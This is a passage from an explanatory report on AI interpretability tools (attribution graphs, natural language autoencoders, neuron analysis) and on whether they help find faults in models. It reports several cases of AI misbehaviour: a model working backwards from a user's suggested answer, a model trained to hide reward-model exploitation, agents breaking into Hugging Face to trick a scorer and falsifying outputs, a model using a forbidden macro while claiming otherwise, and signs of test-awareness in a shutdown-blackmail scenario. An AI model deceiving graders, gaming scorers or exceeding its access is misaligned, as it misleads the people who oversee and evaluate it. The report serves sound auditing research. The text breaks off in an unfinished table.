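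To label a feature, researchers look at what activates it. For addition, Lindsey and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plotted each feature's activation on a grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. A feature that depends on the approximate total appears as a diagonal band, because sums with the same total, such as 30 + 62 and 50 + 42, lie on the same diagonal. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" appears as a regular pattern of dots.

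The stand-in only approximates the original model. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neurons in a small 18-layer model and compared the stand-in's predictions with the original's, using examples where the original had been right but not very confident. Both models had the same most likely next token in about half of the cases.

For a single prompt, the researchers can make the stand-in's output exactly match the original model's by making two corrections. They add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, as an unexplained remainder, and they copy the attention layers' behaviour from the original run instead of recalculating it. The corrected stand-in may still reach that output by different steps.

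These corrections also make it easy to calculate how strongly one feature affects another. The strength of a link is

activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two features

and the total input to a feature is the sum of all the links that lead to it. Researchers call the complete set of features and links an attribution graph.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. Software removes the parts that have little effect on the answer, which typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links may remain. People then group similar features by hand and name each group, for example "the sum is near 92". The simple pair of paths for 36 + 59 is the result of this removal and grouping.

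### Testing the links

A graph describes the stand-in model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Researchers test it by weakening or strengthening a feature's activations in the original model and measuring the effects. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before taking these measurements, which made it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in texts with no plus sign. One was a list of references that cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, which the model correctly predicted as the year of publication. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence for the label, which implies that the replacement should change the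 last digit from 5 to 8.

Another test asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question that takes two steps. The model answered "Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, as well as a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with features for California made the model answer "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised Dallas and Austin as a pair, the swap should not have produced that answer.

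One weakness of these tests is that the changes are sometimes unnaturally strong. To make the model give a synonym of "small" instead of an antonym, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their usual level, and a change that large might work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Some of the measured effects on other features also follow automatically from how the software applies the change. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to effects on the model's final output.

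### Written steps that match and written steps that don't

The same method can show whether a chain of thought matches the computation behind it. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. It wrote that the square root was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 was 4. When they traced how it had produced the 0.8, they found features for the square root of 64, so the written step agreed with the internal one.

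They then replaced the square root with the cosine of 23423, which the model had no practical way to work out. It still wrote down a value as if it had calculated one. The graph contained no sign of such a calculation, and the researchers concluded that the model had guessed. They call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without caring about the truth.

In another version of the cosine question, the user claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. This time the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The graph for the 0.8 led back to the user's 4 and to the 5 in the question. In effect, the model had divided 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would give the suggested answer, and then presented the steps in the opposite order. (With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755 and the right answer is 3.)

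The line "5 × 0.8 = 4" is correct arithmetic in both the honest solution and the backwards one, so a reader could not tell the two apart by checking that line. The example also shows one way a hint can change an answer without appearing in the reasoning, as happened in the planted-hint tests.

The evidence that the model worked backwards is stronger than the evidence that it guessed. The researchers found a path from the user's 4 to the 0.8, but the conclusion that the model guessed depends on their not finding a calculation, and the graphs always leave something out. The model probably did guess, because it would be very surprising if a small model could calculate the cosine of 23423 in a single pass.

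### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from the successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The examples show that a model can add by two parallel paths or work backwards from a hint, but not how often it does either.

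The graphs don't explain attention, which is an important omission. Because the researchers copy the attention layers' behaviour from the original run, a graph can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why. If a model answers a question about a contract with a date from clause 14, the graph could show the date's path from that clause to the answer, but not why the model used clause 14 instead of clause 9, which a lawyer would probably want to know.

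This problem affects even simple prompts. When the model gives "large" as the opposite of "small", the features for "opposite" seem to act mainly by changing which parts of the prompt the attention layers draw on. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a counterexample to their method, because a crucial link in the calculation does not appear in the graph.

The unexplained remainder has the correct numerical effect on the answer, but nobody knows what it represents. A large remainder in a graph at least shows the reader that something is missing, which written reasoning doesn't do.

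The method is also slow. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. Each graph explains just one output token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so nobody could examine all of its working this way.

### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, avoids much of this labour by having a language model write the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. An NLA has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study:

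1. The verbaliser takes an activation, here the whole list of numbers at one token in one layer, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The reconstructor takes only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the list.

The reasoning behind this design is that if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from a text, the text must contain much of the information in the activation. Training minimises the average of

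‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *h* is the original activation, *z* is the verbaliser's text and *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's attempt. This is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers. The reconstructor learns to reduce the distance directly. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, as training makes it more likely to write the kinds of description that led to good reconstructions.

The text passed between the two parts might have become gibberish, since the formula does not require it to be readable. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbaliser to turn activations into summaries of the text so far, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. During the main training, they also penalised the verbaliser for changing its way of writing too much.

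They measured the result by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what the reconstructor would get by ignoring the text and always guessing the mean.

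### From a rabbit to a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on a case already explained with attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues had given Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Features for "rabbit" became active at the end of that line, before the model began the next one. The next line ended in "rabbit", so the model had apparently chosen the rhyme in advance.

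For a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, the NLA's description of the activation at the end of the line also mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the reconstructor on both versions, subtracted one result from the other to get a difference Δ, and added it to the model's activation at that point:

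*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the couplets stopped ending in "rabbit", and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". One line changed from "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the successes were strange, such as a line about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens, that it may matter more in a different layer, or that the reconstruction may not have fully preserved it. The attribution-graph researchers had reported a somewhat better result for the smaller model. They inserted features for a new rhyme word into 25 poems, and the line ended in that word 70% of the time. The two experiments used different models and poems, so they don't show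 which method is better.

It is also possible that adding anything related to mice makes the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model had a plan. In another experiment, which avoids this problem, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 instructions containing a line of code that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and made the corresponding change to the activation. The model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change. Since the edit did not involve the word "odd" or any number, it seems to have altered something the model was using to choose its answer.

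### Does a good reconstruction make the text true?

A good reconstruction shows that the description as a whole carries information about the activation, but not that each sentence in it is true. NLA descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model was processing. In the couplet example, they quoted a nonexistent introduction to the poem. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the passage never mentioned.

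The reconstructions improved as training continued, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same. This is the best evidence that good reconstruction doesn't depend on accurate statements, since false claims should have become rarer if it did.

A false detail can help the reconstructor if it points in the right general direction. For example, the name of the wrong Korean chronicle still shows that the passage is about Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time to see how much each contributed. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims on a related subject damaged it more than deleting irrelevant ones. These results were averages over many descriptions, and the effects within any one description were too erratic to be more than a weak check on a single sentence.

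The researchers also tested whether the verbaliser was passing information in a hidden code, perhaps in its choice of words or the order of its points. They paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their points. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the text.

The researchers look for themes and put more trust in claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. Both habits have some support, because general claims were true more often than specific ones, and repeated claims more often than isolated ones. However, these results are about claims that people can check against the input, such as whether a passage mentions a king. The most important claims are about what the model is planning or suspects, which can't be checked that way, and the same habits may not work as well for them.

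The verbaliser starts as a complete copy of the model, so it could also infer something from an activation that the original model never inferred. Even a perfect reconstruction would not rule this out, because the extra inference might not make the reconstruction worse. An NLA's text is therefore best treated as a well-informed post-hoc explanation. It is a good source of hypotheses, and interventions or attribution graphs can test the important ones.

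### The Jacobian lens

Another recent method produces single words instead of paragraphs. It uses the Jacobian, a table of slopes like the gradients used for attribution, which records how a tiny change in each number in one set would affect a later set. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used it to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given point, whether or not those words appear in its output. Each pattern the method finds corresponds to a particular word (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026). For example, the pattern for "rabbit" might be active while the model is writing about a carrot.

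To build the lens, researchers calculate the slopes at many token positions and average them. This gives each layer one fixed conversion that they can apply to any activation. Averaging works poorly when some positions have very noisy slopes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that sorts activations into clusters, calculates the slopes separately for each cluster, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. This version found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

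The lens doesn't use a second language model to write its output, so the output is less likely to include a made-up story. But a list of words can be ambiguous. For example, "even" and "reward" would not show whether the model predicted a reward for even numbers or for avoiding them.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to features because individual neurons had seemed impossible to interpret. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons has to spread each concept over many neurons, so each neuron responds to an arbitrary mixture of concepts. When Anthropic researchers rated how interpretable the neurons of a small language model were in 2023, the median score was 0 out of 14.

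In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped discover some of the evidence for superposition, argued that this was a mistake. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attributes most of the mess in the old image network to faults in its design and to weak tools. With ordinary design improvements and the same training data, nearly all the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape common to both.

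Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many neurons seem to mix meanings because their meaning spread during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the final neuron might think the combination was arbitrary.

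These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations count, as Cammarata acknowledges. People can usually find a common theme if they look hard enough, so it is more useful to test whether a neuron's description predicts its behaviour. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this with another Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Given only the description, a second AI model could tell with 95% accuracy which passages would activate the neuron, although the alternatives were random passages, which are easy to rule out. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

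Anthropic research fellows Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a related conclusion by studying what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron that makes "John" more likely in two unrelated questions, one about who wrote the fourth Gospel and one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

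This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could add one sensible concept in one context and a different one in another, and still pass. The fellows also found that changing a single neuron usually doesn't make a model get a fact wrong. Facts are spread over many neurons, although the neurons involved mostly stand for related concepts.

According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

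A more specific objection concerns how many neurons matter. Tigges and colleagues had found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests that few neurons matter at any one moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit on error to 23 openly available models. Larger models in a family needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The paper also notes that Tigges and colleagues had left one group of neurons untouched, and that about 18% of the active neurons remain if that group is counted.

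Both sides may be right, because they are applying different tests. In Lipton's distinction between form and scale, Cammarata's evidence is about form (whether each part has a sensible meaning), while the count of 286,000 is about scale. Someone who read one neuron description per second would need more than three days to cover the neurons behind a single token. Researchers would have to select the neurons that matter for a particular answer, as they do with attribution graphs. This may be possible, since inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both small and faithful.

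If it is, neurons have an advantage over trained features. They are parts of the original model, so there is no stand-in that might work differently and no reconstruction error to explain. But they do not always give the best results. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

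### Why two laboratories changed their aim

For years, researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic hoped to explain neural networks completely by dividing them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. Both groups have since put other work first.

Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they were disappointed by progress towards a complete account, including their own. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, and had measured success mainly by how well a few features could reproduce the activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for the features to be good enough for a given purpose.

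The researchers learned more when they tested the method on a practical task. Classifiers built from readable features mostly did no better on unfamiliar data, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Autoencoders were still good at revealing things that nobody had thought to look for, but when researchers already knew what they wanted to find, collecting examples of it usually worked better. In one case, Anthropic researchers wanted to stop a model from behaving differently when it detected a test. The best method was to adjust its activations along a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts, which required no detailed account of the network.

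Nanda and colleagues also list technical obstacles. The error in the reconstructions shows no sign of disappearing. Networks can compensate when researchers disable a part, so disabling it may have little effect even if it normally matters. Many current systems write long chains of thought, use other software and act over many turns, which involves far more computation than completing a sentence about Dallas.

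They regard complete explanation as one approach among several that might work, and want researchers to judge it by whether it helps with real tasks. They do not say that it is impossible or that everyone should stop working on it. They also want their work to be useful within about ten years, partly because they think very powerful AI might arrive sooner. Someone who expects to have much longer could reasonably choose differently.

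Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative, and not only in GPT-6 Astra. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Another reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate harmful things its models have actually done, and often needs to find out what the model was responding to at the time.

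Lindsey says that fully explaining the mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text is turning out to be practical. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor models, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

The new aim seems sensible for an investigator who needs to know why a model did a particular thing. A partial reading can show that an invented cosine came from the user's 4, and an intervention can confirm it. A partial reading is much less useful to someone who wants a guarantee that a model has no bad reasons for what it does, because a bad reason might be in the part nobody has read.

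## Does access to the working help to find and repair faults?

Access to the working helps most when someone has already noticed a fault and wants to know its cause. It is less reliable for finding faults that nobody suspects, and there is little evidence on whether it helps confirm that a repair worked. Reading the training data or testing the model on altered inputs sometimes works just as well.

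Debugging a model means noticing that something is wrong, finding out why, and checking that the repair has removed the problem. An explanation could help with one of these tasks but not the others. Researchers can test which tasks it helps with by planting a fault, so that they know what a good explanation should reveal.

### Heat maps and planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of fault in image classifiers. For one, they pasted every bird in the training pictures onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained classifier could then tell the two classes apart 97% of the time from pictures of the backgrounds alone. Heat maps correctly highlighted the backgrounds.

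The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers mislabelled a tenth of the training pictures, then compared each mislabelled picture's map with the map from a model that had learned the correct label. With every method they tried, the two maps looked much the same. Maps could also look normal when a model received pictures unlike any it was trained on. For example, when given pictures of clothes, a classifier trained on ordinary photographs produced maps similar to those from a classifier trained on clothes.

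The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw the pictures, the model's answers and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend selling the model. They firmly rejected models with wrong training labels or scrambled weights, but mainly because they could see that the answers were wrong. They were less sure about the model that relied on the pictures' backgrounds. Most said the maps did not highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended it.

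Adebayo and colleagues point out that these people could recognise dogs. Someone who can't judge the answers might pay more attention to the maps, but would also know less about what the maps should highlight.

### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people who don't know which shortcut to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures for one class.

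To check that a model had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the same mark to other pictures and counted how often the model's answer changed to the marked class. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every mark and class.

When a hand X-ray had a tag, the faulty model's heat maps were fairly similar to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. They scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 means identical and two random pictures score close to 0. A developer who already suspected the tag could therefore have found support for that suspicion. But the maps for X-rays without a tag gave no indication that the model relied on one. Most methods produced somewhat different maps for the faulty and sound models, but a developer usually has no sound version to compare with.

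The maps also raised false alarms. When the researchers gave a sound model an X-ray with a tag added, the maps' similarity to the ideal map for the faulty model was still between 0.46 and 0.61. This may be because a tag has sharp edges, which some attribution methods highlight whatever the network has learned. A false alarm does little harm if the developer removes the tag and sees that the answer stays the same, but it could waste a lot of time if nobody checks.

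None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

The 2022 study also included 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. Some saw heat maps, some saw the training pictures that had most influenced the model's answer, and others saw the results of a concept test, which measures how much the answer depends on a concept the user has chosen. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings, where 5 means "definitely recommend".

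| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, which suggests doubt but not rejection. A warning without an explanation didn't help either. The median participant rejected the model only after receiving both a warning and the concept test.

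*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the earlier study's pessimistic conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts. Both studies compare explanations of models with and without a shortcut. A measurable difference would show that the explanations contain useful information, but a person looking at a single model would still have to recognise that information.

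Researchers have used heat maps to find unexpected shortcuts, including the photographer's tag in the horse pictures. About a fifth of those pictures had the tag, so someone who looked at 20 maps chosen at random would have had about a 99% chance of seeing at least one tagged picture. Looking at many varied examples therefore seems better than studying a few closely. It would not help with a shortcut that appears in one picture in 10,000, or one with no recognizable shape, such as a slight blur.

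### Why a model answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Readers could see the fault in the replies, but not its cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate a model's activations into text. The descriptions from well before the start of a Russian reply suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker writing in English.

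The word "vodka" in one of the prompts does not fully explain why the model answered in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

In each of the five conversations examined, the model switched to a different language. The NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language that the model later used and almost never mentioned any other foreign language. NLA descriptions contain many false claims, but random mistakes would be unlikely to pick the right language five times.

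The researchers suspected that some training examples combined a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to guess the original language from slight clues. They later found training data that matched this description. They report that NLAs also helped them trace another unusual behaviour to the training data.

The NLA descriptions gave the researchers a specific reason to look for mismatched translations when many other causes were possible. This contribution is easy to overstate, though, because a simple program could have searched the data for English prompts with foreign replies, and someone might have thought to write one after reading the first Russian answer. The researchers' account ends with the discovery of the mismatched examples. A more complete test would train the model without them and check whether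 it stopped switching languages.

### A model with a hidden aim

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a much less obvious fault in a language model by training it to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, the model first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper that listed 52 such biases, including liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

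An investigator wins this "auditing game" by finding the common cause of the model's odd habits, which is that the model has learned about the biases of reward models and is exploiting them. Noticing a habit, such as putting chocolate in an omelette, isn't enough.

Anthropic gave the game to teams of human researchers and later to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent that could question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time. It often fixated on an early idea. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

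Data search and interpretability tools were both important for winning, but they may have helped in much the same way. Agents using one of the tools, a sparse autoencoder, could succeed when its training data included the invented documents but failed when it did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the tool may have been a complicated way to search the documents.

Anthropic trained a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and a sparse autoencoder on general text only. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the NLA but no access to the target model's training data won between 12% and 15% of the time. Agents without the NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, an agent asked for a recipe, received one with chocolate, and found NLA descriptions that connected the chocolate to known reward-model biases.

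This is probably the best evidence so far that reading a model's internals can reveal an unknown fault, but it has limits. The NLA started as a copy of the target model, so it had indirectly learned from the invented documents too, although that would also be true in a real audit. The result also depended on which layer the researchers chose, since an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The researchers had also changed the marking rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, although they checked the automatic marks against 22 reports that two of them had marked by hand.

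The NLA mainly helped the agents connect odd habits to a cause. It made little difference to how many they found.

The NLA did not help agents that could search the early training text, which contained the invented documents. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they assumed the fault came from a later stage of training and mostly looked there. Reading the data can therefore be the quickest way to find a cause, if the cause is in the data and the investigator looks in the right part.

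Even the agents with NLAs failed at least 85% of the time. In the game, the researchers knew that the model had a hidden aim. A developer who audits an ordinary model and finds nothing can't tell whether the audit missed a hidden aim or there was none to find.

Models that don't hide their aims are easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a person working with an automated auditing agent. Together they identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Five models are too few to estimate the success rate reliably, and the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their aims. Anthropic has since released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with different planted behaviours, which should make it easier to compare auditing tools.

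### Establishing a motive after an incident

After an incident, people know that a model did something wrong but may misunderstand why. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described their aim as stealing solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that investigators of serious incidents should ask what "motives" drove the behaviour and how those motives arose.

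Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, mentions less common aims in a summary with the same title, including finding solutions to particular tasks.

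The transcripts show why the agents would not have been satisfied with answers alone. Many were confident that their task was impossible, and they already had a way to produce the answer the scorer required. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, although OpenAI had included no such check. An investigator who saw only the agents' actions would have struggled to discover that this false belief was behind them.

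The repair depends on what the agents were trying to do. If their aim had been to get the answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on protecting them. METR instead points to the impossible tasks, which made up an estimated 30–40% of the test and gave agents a reason to search widely for ways to cheat. Removing those tasks might prevent a similar incident, but would not explain why the agents were willing to act in ways they recognised as unethical. The agreed scope of the investigation did not cover how training had produced that willingness or how to correct it.

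Agents had also deliberately created false outputs in at least 96 of the transcripts, although the ones METR noticed were small, obvious tests. The agents showed little interest in falsifying their written reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. The reasoning may therefore have been more trustworthy here than the record of what the agents did, but it could still have left out influences on their behaviour, as written reasoning often does in planted-hint tests.

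The investigators couldn't test their account by experiment because OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the activity and did not let them run it. For example, they couldn't tell new agents that the scorer checked only the final answer and see whether those agents still joined in. Their conclusion about motive fits the messages, the reasoning and the actions, but it remains an interpretation of records.

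They also couldn't read most of those records themselves. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, to analyse them, with about $400,000 worth of computing. Sol had itself carried out about 5% of the activity. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. METR found no specific sign that Sol was lying, but says it might not have noticed. Written reasoning is therefore much less useful as a check when people need another model to read it.

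### Evidence of motive from inside a model

Anthropic has also used internal evidence to investigate why models misbehave. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, the company found a training transcript in which the model had to complete a task without using macros (small stored programs). The model used one anyway, and its script contained a line stating that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA descriptions suggested the model was trying to mislead a grader, although its written output never mentioned one. Without the descriptions, the line could have been explained as a leftover from an earlier plan.

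Internal evidence can also make a model's behaviour look less sinister. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to use a calculation tool on a sum whose answer was 491, but secretly made the tool return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement, which could look like a deliberate lie about the tool. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then returned to its own answer. They mentioned deception only when the model gave that answer. The researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

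The researchers tested this account with an attribution graph. It showed that features for "ends with 91" became active while the model read the original sum, and that these features influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. This supports the claim that the model had calculated the answer in advance. It is weaker evidence about deception, because a model could know the right answer and still intend to hide its disagreement with the tool.

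The Mythos case depends more on the NLA's text, and nobody can check a claim about motives against the text the model was reading. Even for checkable claims, The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports accuracy of about 64% for general topics and only 24% for specific quotations or numbers. It would therefore be unfair to call a model deceptive because of one sentence in an NLA description.

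### When simpler tools do as well

Developers also need to know whether a sophisticated tool finds more than a simple one. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. They used both to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the detectors' training data. The probes did better and were much simpler, which was one reason the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025.

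A probe needs labelled examples of a fault, whereas a sparse autoencoder might reveal faults that nobody has thought to label. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) at first found autoencoders promising for spotting shortcuts and poor-quality data, but simple methods that didn't use them produced similar results.

The features an autoencoder finds may also not be the ones the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they knew what the autoencoders should find. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Real networks may differ from this artificial data, but a fault may be present even if no feature for it appears.

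Reading a model's outputs can also reveal a lot about its faults. One of Anthropic's auditing agents held hundreds of conversations with models that had planted behaviours, looking for anything worrying. It found seven of the ten behaviours, but it also produced many transcripts that a person had to review. This kind of testing can show that a model flatters users or ignores instructions, but it doesn't explain the cause.

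### Checking that a repair has worked

Developers can often confirm a repair without any explanation. After repairing a classifier that relied on a hospital tag, for example, they can add the tag to new X-rays and count how many answers change. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to establish which of their models were faulty, and it gives a clearer result than a heat map.

Confirming a repair is harder if a language model can recognise a test, because it may behave well only when it seems to be under evaluation. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that it could blackmail the engineer. Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and in one transcript its written reasoning did not mention that this might be a test. But the NLA descriptions suggested that it had recognised the situation as artificial.

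Anthropic found similar signs in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share for training. Nobody can observe directly whether a model has recognised a test, so the researchers checked the measure by making the prompts of eleven tests more realistic, which should lower the rate. The rate fell or stayed the same in every test.

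The percentages are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model recognises a test. In the blackmail test, the NLAs detected less awareness than the model's written reasoning showed, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. Comparing tests could still help a developer judge a repair. If the bad behaviour disappeared only in tests that the model seemed to recognise, the developer would have good reason to doubt that the fault had gone.

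## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Explanations usually help people only a little in telling right answers from wrong ones. In many experiments, they made people more willing to accept a model's answers, including the wrong ones. Explanations have helped most when they made an answer quick to check and the reader knew enough to check it.

### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

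People rely on a model appropriately if they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is called over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is called under-reliance.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and someone has to decide whether to accept each answer. These numbers are invented.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
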